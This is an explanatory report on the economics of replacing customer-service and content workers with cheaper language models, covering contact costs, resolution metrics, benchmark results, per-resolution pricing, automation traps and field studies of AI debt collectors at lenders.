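# Replacing customer-service and content staff with cheaper, weaker language models: why firms accept lower quality and what follows

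## How customer-service and content work are paid for, measured and handed to language models

Customer service is answering customers' questions, complaints and requests. Content work is the writing, translating and illustrating that firms order for their websites, manuals, advertisements and publications. Since 2023 firms have handed part of both to large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text. In some cases the model does the job worse than the people it replaces but costs far less. Whether the switch is profitable depends first on how firms buy and measure the work.

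### What a contact costs

A contact is one customer request by phone, chat or email, from opening to closing. An agent is a human worker who handles contacts, while software that does so is called a chatbot or an AI agent. Most contacts go first to a first-line agent, who follows written procedures, resolves common requests and passes the rest to specialists with more knowledge, authority and pay. *Customer Service Operations* (Dada, Hathaway and Kagan, 2025) treats the first-line agent as a gatekeeper who tries one solution after another and decides after each failure whether to continue or transfer the customer. The first agent explains what has happened so far in a warm transfer, but gives the next person no context in a cold one.

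Many firms get their first-line workers from an outsourcer, a company that supplies service or content workers to other firms, often from another country. BlackBeltHelp, the outsourcer that Dada and colleagues interviewed, handles requests for clients in higher education and sends the hard ones back to the clients' own staff.

Firms pay customer-service agents' wages and, because many agents leave, also pay repeatedly to replace them. In the United States 2.8 million people did this work in 2024, at a median wage of $20.59 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*. New agents typically need a high-school diploma and a short period of on-the-job training. Enterprise Connect (2026), a trade outlet, cites an average turnover of 40–45% a year and a cost of $20,000 to replace one agent, with another estimate as high as $46,000. McKinsey's *Boosting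 contact center performance through employee engagement* puts the replacement cost at $10,000 to $20,000. Much of the data on turnover and replacement comes from companies that sell to contact centres, so these figures are rough. At 40% turnover and $20,000 per replacement, a firm spends $8,000 a year per position on replacing people, a little under a fifth of the median annual wage.

ContactBabel's *The 2026 US Contact Center Decision-Makers’ Guide*, a survey of 207 US organisations, put the average cost of an inbound call at $7.20. That was 23% more than a web chat (about $5.85) and 47% more than an email (about $4.90). At the median wage, $7.20 buys 21 minutes of an agent's time, but it also has to cover supervisors, software and premises. Firms pay agents while they wait for the next call and write up the last one as well as while they talk, which is why ContactBabel's *The 2026-27 US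 Contact Center HR & Operational Benchmarking Report* (2026) includes talk, idle and wrap-up time in its performance measures. Nearly all of these costs grow with the number of contacts, whereas a chatbot's costs lie mostly in building and maintaining it, with a small charge for each use if it runs on a language model.

### What a text costs

Content work is organised more loosely. Some firms employ writers and translators on salary. Others pay freelancers by the word for translation, by the piece for articles or illustrations, and by the hour for editing. Agencies take orders from clients, divide the work among freelancers, check the results and keep a margin. The price of a finished text therefore includes the writer's fee, editing and coordination, but usually no paid waiting time and little training, since freelancers bear those costs themselves.

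A firm that replaces salaried customer-service agents with a model has to dismiss them or wait for them to leave, but it can replace freelance content workers by no longer ordering from them, and their lost work doesn't appear in redundancy counts. The damage from poor content is also harder to see, because a reader who dislikes a clumsy product description just goes elsewhere, while a customer with an unsolved billing problem calls again.

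### How a language model does the work

Older chatbots ran on menus and decision trees in which a developer had set every path in advance. The bots that BlackBeltHelp offered in late 2022 were more flexible, but engineers still trained them on one type of request at a time, starting with the most common. A language model can take a request in the customer's own words and write a new reply. Unlike a menu of fixed answers, it may also give a reply that is fluent but false.

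On its own, such a model has no access to the customer's order or the firm's refund rules. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers, gave a model the data and rules it needed to answer a common question, where a customer's card is. The team rewrote the procedures for human agents as ordered steps for the model. The model retrieves the delivery data, compares it with the expected date, asks questions that depend on the type of address, such as whether there is a concierge or a PO box, and offers a new card if nothing else helps. It uses software tools to fetch the customer's profile, check the delivery and reissue the card. Reissuing a card changes the bank's records, as a refund or a rebooked flight would elsewhere, so the model needs the firm's permission to act. Under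 its escalation rules, the model passes the contact to a human when a request falls outside its procedures, when it cannot retrieve the data it needs, or when its confidence in the answer is low.

The first version of Nubank's chatbot could only look up help documents and transfer the customer. The best later version raised the share of customers who finished without a human by 29 percentage points over the first. The team had also changed the procedures, the length of replies and the detection of frustrated customers, among other things, so the gain did not come only from letting the chatbot act. But a chatbot that cannot act can at best tell a customer how to get a new card, and someone else then has to send it.

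The same model can also assist a human agent by finding the right document, drafting a reply or summarising the call, while the agent decides what the customer gets. The firm still pays for a person's time on every contact, though perhaps for less of it. In replacement, no person works on the contact. Although the two differ clearly on a single contact, both can reduce the number of agents a firm needs. If assistance cuts the time per contact by a fifth and the number of contacts stays the same, 80 agents can do what 100 did. The corresponding middle case in content work is post-editing, in which a firm pays a person to correct machine-made text rather than to write or translate it from scratch.

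Replacement is still limited but growing. The organisations in ContactBabel's survey handled 18% of web chats without a human agent, up from 6% in 2020. In an October 2025 survey of 321 service leaders by the research company Gartner (2026), 20% said they had reduced the number of agents because of AI, and nearly 80% planned to move at least some agents into new roles.

### What firms measure

The containment rate is the share of contacts that end without reaching a human, whether or not the chatbot solved the problem. The resolution rate is the share in which the customer's problem was solved. Suppose 100 contacts start with a chatbot and turn out as follows.

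| Outcome | Contacts |
|---|---|
| The chatbot solves the problem | 45 |
| The contact ends with the chatbot, problem unsolved | 25 |
| The chatbot escalates and an agent solves the problem | 27 |
| The chatbot escalates and the problem stays unsolved | 3 |

Seventy contacts never reach a human, so containment is 70%. The chatbot solved 45 problems, so its own resolution rate is 45%. The rate for the whole operation, including human agents, is 72%. A manager who looks only at containment counts the 25 contacts in the second row as savings, but they include customers who gave up, believed a wrong answer, or will call back later.

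Customers who phone the next day create repeat contacts, which are returns with the same problem within a set period, often a week or a month. If 15 of the 25 come back, the firm handles 115 contacts for 100 problems. It may not notice, because the first attempt was in a chat window and the next comes by phone, in another system. According to ContactBabel, 25% of callers had already tried and failed to solve their issue online.

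Firms also use hybrid measures, whose exact definitions matter. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) defines Nubank's self-service rate as the share of sessions in which customers completed the case with the AI agent without asking for a human. This is stricter than containment because the case has to be complete. The rate does not measure whether the customer came back, and Gupta and colleagues list return and resolution rates separately for some of the bank's AI agents.

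Satisfaction scores come from surveys after the contact. In the simplest, customers say whether they were satisfied. For the net promoter score, they rate how likely they are to recommend the firm, usually from 0 to 10, and the firm subtracts the percentage of detractors (0 to 6) from the percentage of promoters (9 or 10). The score runs from −100 to +100. Nubank's card-delivery AI agent scored 37 points higher than its first version. A shift of 18.5% of respondents from detractor to promoter would be enough to produce that gain, so it does not mean that 37% more customers were content.

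Few customers answer such surveys. In one of Nubank's live tests, the self-service rate was based on about 27,800 sessions and the satisfaction score on about 2,000 responses. Gupta and colleagues also point out that a chatbot's score can easily be raised by transferring hard cases and frustrated customers to people. The chatbot is then scored on easier cases than the agents are, so comparing the two scores makes it look better than it is.

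### Weaker than the worker, weaker than the best model

"Weaker" can mean that the software does worse than the worker it replaces. The quality gap is the difference between their results on a stated measure. It can differ from job to job. For example, a chatbot may handle lost cards as well as human agents do but handle debts much worse.

It can also mean that the firm uses a weaker model than it could buy, usually because the weaker one is cheaper or faster. Gradient Labs, a start-up that automates support for banks, ran its service on GPT-4.1 and on the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4, according to OpenAI's *Gradient Labs gives every bank customer an AI account manager* (2026). None of these was OpenAI's strongest model at the time.

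A model can be weak in one sense and not in the other. Alcobaça and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 in Nubank's card-management AI agent with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model whose weights anyone can download. In simulated conversations, Qwen at first failed a check on retrieving information 35% of the time, against 2% for GPT-5.2, and the team revised its instructions. With real customers, the self-service rate then rose by 8.8 percentage points and satisfaction did not measurably change. Because the instructions changed along with the model, the result does not show which model is better, but it does show that a firm can switch from a well-known model to a cheaper one without a measurable drop in customer satisfaction. Conversely, the best model on the market may still do worse than an experienced specialist.

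Most published company cases concern models from 2023 to 2025, and the best models have improved a lot since then. In August 2025, GPT-5 matched or beat human experts on 38.8% of the professional tasks in an OpenAI test; by December, GPT-5.2 did so on 70.9%, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 generation. The top score on the *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, a test of simulated telecom support run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, is 99.1%, and small models are among the leaders, so the test no longer separates good systems from very good ones.

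Bank support is harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests models on customer support for a fictional bank with 698 internal documents. The average task requires about 19 of the documents and more than nine actions, some of which the model can discover only by reading them. In March 2026 the best system completed 25.5% of the tasks. Even when the researchers provided the right documents, the best result was just under 40%, so finding them was only part of the difficulty. The top score on the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) is now 51.3%, though part of the rise may be due to a new version of the test and upgraded graders, both introduced in August.

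*Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that a run of the original test in this family succeeds if the database ends in exactly the right state and the replies contain the required information. A language model plays the customer, which the paper considers an unreliable stand-in for a human. Nubank's data support this view. Customers wrote 50 words or fewer in 89% of its real conversations, but only 22% of the simulated customers were that brief.

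A chatbot can also reach the right result without following the required procedure. For example, a US bank that wants written confirmation of a disputed payment must tell the customer so, and a chatbot can file the dispute correctly but leave that out. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 tasks in banking, insurance, healthcare and other regulated services. The models reached the right result in 69% of runs, but they both reached it and followed every required step in only 14%. The newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-5.4, so stronger models may do better. The 14% is approximate because a language model judged much of the procedure, and it agreed with a human expert on 88% of the runs used to calibrate it.

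All these scores are for text, but 71% of inbound contacts in the United States still come by phone, according to Smart Customer Service's *The Omnichannel Reality Check*. In *τ-Voice*, a test of systems from early 2026 or before, voice agents completed 31–51% of service tasks under clean conditions, compared with 85% for GPT-5 working in text. With background noise and a range of accents, the voice agents completed 26–38%.

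## When a cheaper and worse substitute raises a firm's profit

A chatbot that solves fewer problems than the agents it replaces can still raise a firm's profit if it saves more money than its additional failures cost. How large a drop in quality the firm can accept depends mainly on the cost of each failure, which firms rarely know well.

### The break-even rule

Let c_h be the cost of a contact handled by a human agent and c_m the cost of one handled by a language model. The agent solves a share p_h of contacts and the model a smaller share p_m. Each contact that goes wrong costs the firm L, the failure cost, which covers repeat work, refunds, liability and lost customers. The average contact then costs c_h + (1 − p_h)L with an agent and c_m + (1 − p_m)L with the model. The model is cheaper overall when

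c_h − c_m > (p_h − p_m)L.

The left side is the saving per contact, and the right side is the quality gap, measured in resolution rates, multiplied by the cost of a failure. Dividing the saving by the gap gives the break-even failure cost. If a failure costs more than that, the firm earns more by keeping its agents.

In an invented example, an agent costs $6 per contact and solves 85% of problems, while a chatbot costs $1 and solves 65%. The chatbot saves $5 per contact but fails on 20 more contacts in every 100, so replacing the agent raises profit only if each failure costs the firm less than $25. If a failure leads to one repeat contact, which an agent handles for $6, and a 10% chance of losing a customer worth $200, it costs $26 and replacement lowers profit. If the chance of losing the customer is 8%, a failure costs $22 and replacement raises profit.

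| Average cost per contact | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Handling the contact | $6.00 | $1.00 |
| Failures, at $26 each | $3.90 | $9.10 |
| Total, at $26 per failure | $9.90 | $10.10 |
| Failures, at $22 each | $3.30 | $7.70 |
| Total, at $22 per failure | $9.30 | $8.70 |

On a million contacts a year, the firm loses $200,000 in one case and gains $600,000 in the other, only because the share of customers who leave after a failure differs by two percentage points. The $5 saving already appears in the firm's accounts, but to measure how many customers leave because of a failure, the firm has to follow thousands of them for months and compare those whose problem it solved with similar customers whose problem it didn't.

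A chatbot's failures probably cost more than an agent's, but the simple rule assumes they cost the same. An agent who can't solve a problem will often admit it, whereas a language model may give a fluent false answer that the customer then acts on. If an agent's failure costs $22 and a chatbot's costs $26, the total cost per contact is $9.30 with the agent and $10.10 with the chatbot, so replacement loses 80 cents per contact. The rule also leaves out the cost of building the chatbot. At a gain of 60 cents per contact, a firm that spends $300,000 on setup needs 500,000 contacts to recover the money. A bank handles that many in weeks, but a small retailer may never do so.

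### Who accepts lower quality

By the same rule, the largest quality gap a firm can tolerate is the saving divided by the failure cost. With a saving of $5 and a failure cost of $25, that gap is 20 percentage points. If a water company's customers can't go elsewhere, a failure costs it little more than the $6 repeat contact, so the same saving lets it tolerate a gap of about 83 points. Almost any chatbot would therefore raise the company's profit, though this calculation excludes the hours its customers lose.

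A firm can also accept a larger gap when less money is at stake. If the customer in the example is worth $20 rather than $200, a 10% chance of losing them adds only $2 to the failure cost, and the firm can accept a gap of more than 60 points. For a bank whose mortgage customer is worth $3,000, even a 2% chance of losing that customer brings the failure cost to $66 and shrinks the tolerable gap to about 8 points. The same bank may therefore sensibly automate questions about lost cards and keep people on mortgages.

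Some buyers can't see the quality they are getting. A firm that orders a translation into Korean usually has nobody who can judge it. Similarly, people choose a phone or an insurance policy before they need help with it, so they can't easily compare firms on support. Poor quality may still lose the firm sales, but nobody traces the lost sales back to it, so managers tend to treat the loss as zero.

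Managers may also have personal incentives to ignore part of the cost. The head of a service department who has to meet this year's budget sees the repeat contacts, but the lost customers appear in another department's sales figures. For that manager, the failure cost is $6 even if it is $26 for the firm. Klarna's chief executive later conceded that the payment company had given cost too much weight in its decisions. Emily Potosky, an analyst at Gartner, argues that firms are "cutting agents to fund AI," not because the technology is ready. If she is right, firms set the software budget first and then cut staff to fund it, without comparing resolution rates. This is one analyst's interpretation of the market, though, and Gartner sells advice to these managers.

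### Savings come early and losses late

A firm's wage bill falls in the first month after its human agents leave. The losses come in stages, with repeat contacts within days, refunds and disputes within months, and cancellations when contracts come up for renewal.

A decision that loses money overall can look excellent for more than a year, because the savings arrive before most of the lost income. Suppose the firm in the example handles 100,000 contacts a month, has a 10% chance of losing a customer after a failure, and earns each customer's $200 at $10 a month for 20 months. Ignoring interest and set-up costs, the chatbot saves $500,000 a month. It also causes 20,000 additional failures a month, which add $120,000 in repeat-contact costs and cause 2,000 more customers to leave. In the first month the firm loses only $20,000 of income from those customers, so it is $360,000 ahead.

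The lost income grows by $20,000 every month until the twentieth month, as more customers leave. After a year the firm has still gained $3 million. From the twentieth month on it loses $20,000 a month, which equals the 20 cents per contact in the table. If it returned to human agents at the end of that month, it would have gained $3.4 million by then, but it would later lose another $3.8 million in income from customers who had already left.

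A manager who judged the change after twelve months would honestly call it a success. Undoing it later is expensive because the experienced agents have found other jobs and the firm has to recruit and train new ones. Gartner warns that firms which try to cut staff quickly risk "expensive rollbacks".

### What an AI-resolved contact costs

Sellers of customer-service software used to charge for each human user. Several now charge for each problem the AI agent solves. The Zendesk prices below come from *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service* (Tutova, 2026). The prices for Fin, Intercom's AI agent, come from the payments company Stripe. The Salesforce prices come from Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* and from Salesforce (2025).

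| Product | Price | The firm pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Zendesk automated resolutions | $1.50 bought in advance, otherwise $2 | each contact the AI agent resolves |
| Zendesk Unlimited (early access) | from $0.99 | each issue resolved by AI, a person or both |
| Fin | $0.99 | each resolution |
| Salesforce Help Agent | $2 | each resolution |
| Salesforce Flex Credits | $0.10 | each action the AI agent takes |

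ContactBabel's average cost for an inbound call handled by a person is $7.20. Gartner's *Benchmarks to Assess Your Customer Service Costs* (2024) put the median at $13.50 for a contact with human help by phone, chat or email, and at $1.84 for self-service. The two human figures lead to different decisions, because against a $1 chatbot with a 20-point gap, the break-even failure cost is $31 at ContactBabel's figure and $62.50 at Gartner's. Firms that use a low-cost outsourcer abroad have much less to gain. If an agent there costs $2.50 per contact, the break-even is $7.50.

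Multiplying the price per resolution by the resolution rate gives c_m, the cost per contact. At $2 per resolution and a 65% resolution rate, the average contact costs $1.30, because the firm isn't charged for the other 35%, though it still has to handle those contacts some other way, usually with its agents. With a charge per action, the firm pays whether or not the problem is resolved. At the same resolution rate, Salesforce's 10 cents per action is cheaper than its $2 per resolution if contacts average fewer than 13 actions.

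The bill depends on how the vendor defines a resolved conversation, and Constellation Research expects "haggling over definitions". According to Tutova, Zendesk charges only if the conversation stays closed for 72 hours and an AI check finds that the AI agent dealt with the issue. It can therefore charge for a conversation even if the customer comes back on the fourth day. Salesforce does not charge if the customer asks for a human or gives negative feedback, but most customers give no feedback, and one who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain. Both sets of terms protect the firm from paying for obvious failures, but the firm still bears the cost of those that emerge later.

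Today's prices may also be a poor guide to future ones. Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2030 the cost per resolution with generative AI will exceed $3, more than with many offshore human agents. It expects data centres to become more expensive, AI vendors to end customer subsidies so that they can make a profit, and firms to give AI more complicated requests, which use more computing and require expensive specialists. Clark notes in *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?* that, besides model use, firms pay for the software that coordinates the steps, the controls on what the AI agent may do, and the systems that find the right documents.

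Fin's history supports part of this argument. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that Intercom charged $0.99 per resolution when it expected each one to cost $1.21, so early customers were subsidized. But Intercom's chief executive says Fin later became profitable, and its quoted price is still $0.99. The subsidy ended because costs fell, without the price rise that Gartner predicts. Gartner's forecast could still prove right for the average contact if chatbots take on much harder work, even if answering a simple question about a delivery gets cheaper every year.

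### Cheaper models move the line

The cost of a given AI capability is falling fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on tests of mathematics, science and games. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for $0.0004. The full study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), estimates that across five tests the cost has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The cost falls fastest just after models first reach a score, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to less than fivefold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye call such tests an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market, and none of the five concerns customer service.

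Cheaper model use has only a small direct effect on costs for a firm that wants to replace agents. Suppose model use accounts for 20 cents of the $1 per contact and becomes 13 times cheaper. The contact then costs 81.5 cents, and the break-even failure cost rises from $25 to about $26. Even a free chatbot would raise it only to $30. The firm's ability to buy a better model for the same money matters much more.

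| Case | Agent's cost | Chatbot's cost | Quality gap | Break-even failure cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $6 | $1 | 20 points | $25 |
| Chatbot costs nothing | $6 | $0 | 20 points | $30 |
| Better chatbot at the same cost | $6 | $1 | 10 points | $50 |
| Better still | $6 | $1 | 5 points | $100 |
| Chatbot at $3 per contact | $6 | $3 | 20 points | $15 |
| Better chatbot at $3 per contact | $6 | $3 | 10 points | $30 |

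Halving the quality gap doubles the break-even cost per failure. With the gap halved, a firm could pay $3 per contact and still tolerate a higher cost per failure than in the original example. A firm that rejected replacement in 2024 because each failure cost it $40 may therefore favor it in late 2026, even if its wages and customers haven't changed. Whether it should replace staff depends on how much the gap has actually narrowed for its own contacts.

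The same rule applies to the choice between a strong model and a weak one. If the strong model costs 10 cents more per contact and a failure costs $25, it pays for itself by solving four more problems in every thousand. So the weak model makes sense mainly where it performs almost as well, as it often does on simple, frequent requests. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a post on the blog of the software company CatalystNeuro, notes that much useful work needs only a good-enough model applied many thousands of times. In *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025) likewise assign broad, low-risk tasks to general-purpose models and high-stakes tasks to specialised systems.

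Volume matters because most of the cost of making a small model work barely changes with the number of contacts. Engineers must rewrite its instructions, test it and watch it for errors, as Nubank's team did when it moved to a cheaper model. Hasan and colleagues describe this as a shift of complexity, in which the chat window is simple for the customer because compliance staff, technical infrastructure and specialists deal with the difficulties behind it. If it takes $500,000 to adapt a small model that saves 10 cents per contact, a firm with ten million contacts a year recovers the money in six months. A firm with 100,000 would need 50 years, so it would do better to pay for the larger model.

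When a firm pays per resolution, the vendor usually chooses the model, and the vendor's interests differ from the firm's. Suppose a stronger model costs 5 cents more per contact and solves two more problems in a hundred. The improvement is worth 50 cents per contact to a firm that loses $25 on each unsolved problem. A vendor that charges 99 cents per resolution would earn only about 2 cents more per contact, which is less than the added cost, so it keeps the weaker model. Competition limits this because firms can compare vendors' resolution rates and switch, but only if they measure resolution themselves.

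### When competitors replace their staff too

A firm's failure cost depends partly on its competitors. Customers frustrated by a chatbot are more likely to leave if another company still employs human agents. In the example, suppose that 10% of customers leave after a failure while competitors employ agents, but only 5% leave once competitors use chatbots too. The failure cost then falls from $26 to $16, and a firm that was right not to switch first now saves $1.80 per contact by switching. Service gets worse across the industry even though no firm has made a mistake. The firms may keep the savings or, if they compete hard on price, pass them on to customers.

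The gain to the economy from such a change can be small. When a failure costs $22, the chatbot lowers the firm's total cost per contact by 6%, from $9.30 to $8.70. Spending on agents, including the repeat contacts they handle, falls by 70%, from $6.90 to $2.10. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this so-so automation, which *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes as displacing workers without large productivity gains. Technology that greatly lowers costs tends to create work elsewhere, because prices fall, people buy more and firms need workers to meet the demand. A 6% saving creates little such work to offset the lost jobs. The firm's accounts also measure the economy's gain imperfectly. They include the loss of customers to competitors, which hardly affects the economy as a whole, but omit the real loss of customers' time.

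### How every firm can end up worse off

Workers who lose their pay also spend less. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, study what happens when many firms in one region automate. Their model describes law practices, architects, accountants and other local professional services, whose clients earn much of their income nearby, and it treats a firm's team as a fixed expense. It does not describe call centres, which often serve a whole country from abroad and vary the number of agents with the number of contacts.

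Every firm already uses a language model and decides only how many people to keep beside it. A firm that keeps its full team of ℓ workers, at wage w, does better work and can charge more per job. It therefore spends a smaller share of its income on model fees. Let b_H be the share of each dollar of sales left after those fees when the firm keeps its team, and b_A the smaller share left when it automates. Sales are M in either case, because clients have a fixed amount to spend and buy fewer jobs when each one costs more. If automation replaces a share d of the team, profits before other costs are

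b_H·M − wℓ with the full team, and

b_A·M − w(1 − d)ℓ with automation.

The team earns the firm an extra (b_H − b_A)M and costs it an extra wdℓ. Keeping the full team is therefore worthwhile only when the market is busy enough that M exceeds wdℓ/(b_H − b_A).

Suppose each firm in a region employs ten workers at $80,000 a year and can save $400,000 a year by automating half of their jobs. With b_H at 0.8 and b_A at 0.6, a firm needs sales of $2 million to justify keeping its full team. Clients from outside the region spend $1.7 million with each firm. Workers spend half their wages on local services, and the owners live elsewhere. If all firms keep their teams, workers' spending adds $400,000 to each firm's sales, bringing them to $2.1 million. If all automate, that spending adds only $200,000, and sales are $1.9 million. One firm's profit then depends on its own choice and everyone else's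 as follows.

| | Others keep their teams | Others automate |
|---|---|---|
| The firm keeps its team | $880,000 | $720,000 |
| The firm automates | $860,000 | $740,000 |

The firm earns $20,000 more by doing what the others do, whether they keep their teams or automate. Both situations can therefore last, but every firm earns $140,000 less when all of them automate. A firm that then rebuilds its team alone lowers its own profit, because it pays the whole payroll while nearly all of the additional spending goes to other businesses.

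A temporary slump can push the region from one state to the other. If outside clients cut their spending to $1.45 million per firm, sales are $1.85 million even with full teams, and firms automate. When outside spending returns to $1.7 million, sales recover only to $1.9 million, and firms stay automated even though the models have not improved. Expectations can have the same effect. Banerjee and Wang show that firms that can reorganise only occasionally may automate simply because they expect others to.

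Falling wages don't necessarily solve the problem. They make a team cheaper but leave workers with less to spend, so within limits the region can still end up with firms either automating or keeping their teams. Local ownership doesn't necessarily solve it either, because an automated firm still sends a larger share of its sales to a model supplier outside the region. New jobs for the displaced workers help if they keep spending their pay locally. The proposed remedy is a payment from firms that automate to firms that keep their teams. Once all the teams are back, the payments end and firms continue to keep their teams.

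*The AI Layoff Trap* starts from the same loss of spending and reaches a gloomier result. In its basic version, AI does each task as well as a worker, so quality plays no part. Suppose that automating a task saves a firm $10 and reduces spending on the whole industry's products by $12. With six equal firms, the one that automates loses only $2 of that spending, for a net gain of $8, so it automates regardless of what the others do. When all six automate, each saves $10 per task but loses $12. An agreement to hold back would benefit everybody, but each firm would gain by breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem. Excess automation grows with the number of firms, and a monopolist would avoid it because it bears the full loss of demand.

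The two theories differ, then, on whether a firm will keep its team if enough others keep theirs. In Banerjee and Wang's theory it will, so temporary payments are enough. Better AI can make automating more profitable even then. If b_A in the numerical example rises from 0.6 to 0.62, a firm earns $902,000 by automating while the others keep their teams, compared with $880,000 if it keeps its own. Every firm then automates regardless of what the others do, as in *The AI Layoff Trap*, and each earns $778,000.

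Both papers are theoretical, and the size of the effect depends on how much of their pay displaced workers used to spend on the products of the firms that dismissed them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an example in which that share is half, AI costs 30% of the wage, and new income replaces 30% of lost pay. With many competing firms, the industry then automates twice as much as would be best for its own profits. Half is a reasonable share for a whole regional economy but far too high for one industry, since bank agents, for example, spend much less than half their wages on bank fees. If the share is 1%, the industry automates only about 1% more than would be best for its profits. Each bank can therefore ignore the effect on its own sales when it considers replacing its agents, even if the combined loss of spending across all industries is large.

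## How automated agents and people compare on the same service work

To apply the break-even rule, a firm has to know its quality gap, which it can measure fairly only by giving people and software similar work. An online lender in China did this with calls to late borrowers, once as a side effect of a company rule and once on purpose. Economists then followed the repayments for a year.

### Debt collection at a Chinese lender

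In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 22 million overdue debts that entered collection between April 2021 and late 2022. The average late payment was 1,128 yuan, about $160. Human and AI callers both told borrowers what they owed, warned them of the consequences and tried to get a promise to pay.

The AI callers were voice systems from about 2021, before modern language models. Borrowers could easily recognise their voices as artificial. The software sorted each reply into one of seven categories, such as an offer to pay within two hours or a claim to have paid already, and answered from a script. If a reply fitted none of them, for example because the borrower was shouting, the software ended the conversation. It used the same script on the second day after the due date as it did months later.

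For borrowers who had been late before, the company rule divided cases by the principal left to repay. AI callers took cases of 300 yuan (about $42) or less and almost always kept them. Human callers took over all larger debts by the sixth day at the latest. A borrower with 299 yuan left differs very little from one with 301, so a jump in repayments at the cut-off most likely comes from the change of caller. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design.

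The deliberate experiment used larger debts. Each month the lender randomly selected 10% of those on which the borrower was late for the second time. AI callers handled half of the selected debts on days 2 to 5, and people took over on day 6. People handled the other half from the start.

Choi and colleagues measured the money collected as a share of the amount initially overdue, slightly discounting later payments. The table shows the shortfall with AI callers, in percentage points.

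| Days after the due date | AI callers throughout (small debts) | AI callers on days 2–5, then people (larger debts) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 30 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 360 | about 5 | 0.7 |

The 4-point gap on day 2 understates the difference between AI and human callers, because AI callers also handled about 80% of the debts just above the cut-off in the first days. In the randomised experiment, the gap grew to 12 points by day 5, about a quarter of what human callers had collected by then. After people took over from the AI callers, the gap fell to 2 points by day 10.

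In cases that stayed with AI callers, the gap with human callers narrowed after the first month, partly because the software was still phoning borrowers almost twice a day a year later, when human callers made far fewer calls. The final gap was only about 2 points for borrowers with good credit scores, who may have needed little more than a reminder, and was larger for those with poor scores.

### Why the AI callers collected less

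The calls on day 2 partly explain the difference. Choi and colleagues compared the first call that each borrower answered, adjusting for the time of day. Conversations with AI callers were 31 seconds shorter than those with human callers. The share of borrowers who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower, and the share who paid that day was 18 points lower. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on AI callers within ten seconds, so they did not simply refuse to talk to a machine.

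Borrowers also took a promise to a machine less seriously. Those who promised an AI caller they would pay were 20 percentage points less likely to do so by the end of the day than those who promised a person. Human callers accepted promises to pay by the end of the next day, while the software accepted only same-day promises. That difference may inflate the 21-point figure, but it can't explain why borrowers who had promised a person were more likely to pay on the same day.

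Part of the human callers' advantage came from when and whom they called rather than from the conversations. They left less time between calls, which accounts for about 1.7 points of the 8.8-point gap on day 2. They also phoned borrowers' parents and colleagues more often. In April 2022 the lender stopped all such calls before day 5, and the gap through day 4 fell from 13.3 points to 9.4. So some of the advantage came from pressuring borrowers through people they knew, which few borrowers would consider better service.

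The gap of 0.7 points after a year is small, but it remained after nearly twelve months of human calls. Borrowers whom AI had called first were also more likely to miss later payments. Among borrowers called only by people, 60% also missed their next payment, and the rate was 2.3 points higher among those AI had called first. The difference was still 1.3 points on the twelfth payment. A lender that judged its AI callers only by how much of the current debt they collected would have overlooked these later missed payments.

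Choi and colleagues tested whether any poor start does such damage by looking at borrowers whose first call came at a weekend or from an inexperienced person. Those shortfalls disappeared within days, but they were initially only 1.5 and 1.1 points, compared with 9 for the AI callers. A person who collected as little as the AI might still have done the same lasting harm.

Software upgrades during 2021 raised what AI callers collected in the first five days by 3 points. The people who took over on day 6 then collected less, because more of the willing borrowers had already paid, so the total hardly changed. The upgrades also did not measurably reduce the long-term damage.

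### The result after wages

An AI call cost the lender almost nothing, while each minute of a human caller's phone time in the first days cost about 1.16 yuan in fixed pay, plus a small commission. After deducting wages, Choi and colleagues still found a shortfall from using AI callers on debts near 300 yuan, but after about eight months it was too small to distinguish from zero. In the randomised experiment, the difference also faded when they counted every debt equally. When they weighted debts by size, starting with AI callers still cost the lender 0.39% of the overdue amount after a year, or about 4 yuan on an overdue payment of 1,000 yuan.

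The AI callers did no better than people, and matched them only on small debts. A minute of talk costs the same whether the borrower owes 300 yuan or 5,000, but a bad call can lose more money on the larger debt. The calculation leaves out the cost of recruiting, training and managing more than 2,000 callers, and the cost of developing the software. The two options differ by only 4 yuan per 1,000, so either omitted cost could change which one is cheaper.

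### Studies in which machines matched or beat people

*Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*, published in *Manufacturing & Service Operations Management*, reports another pair of randomised field experiments, also in loan collection, with a very different result. The firm told its human and AI collectors which emotions to show, and borrowers weren't told that some of the collectors were software. When the instructions suited the case, friendly for a borrower who was slightly late and stern for one who was repeatedly late, the AI collectors outperformed people by 49–94%. When the instructions were unsuitable, the AI collectors did worse than people because they followed the instructions exactly.

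Whether the software did better or worse than the staff depended on what managers told it to do. Human employees showed the prescribed emotions less accurately, which costs the firm money when its instructions are good and may protect it when they are bad. This may explain part of the conflict with the results from the Chinese lender, whose AI callers used one script for everybody in a plainly artificial voice. Neither study tested that explanation, and the two firms differed in other ways.

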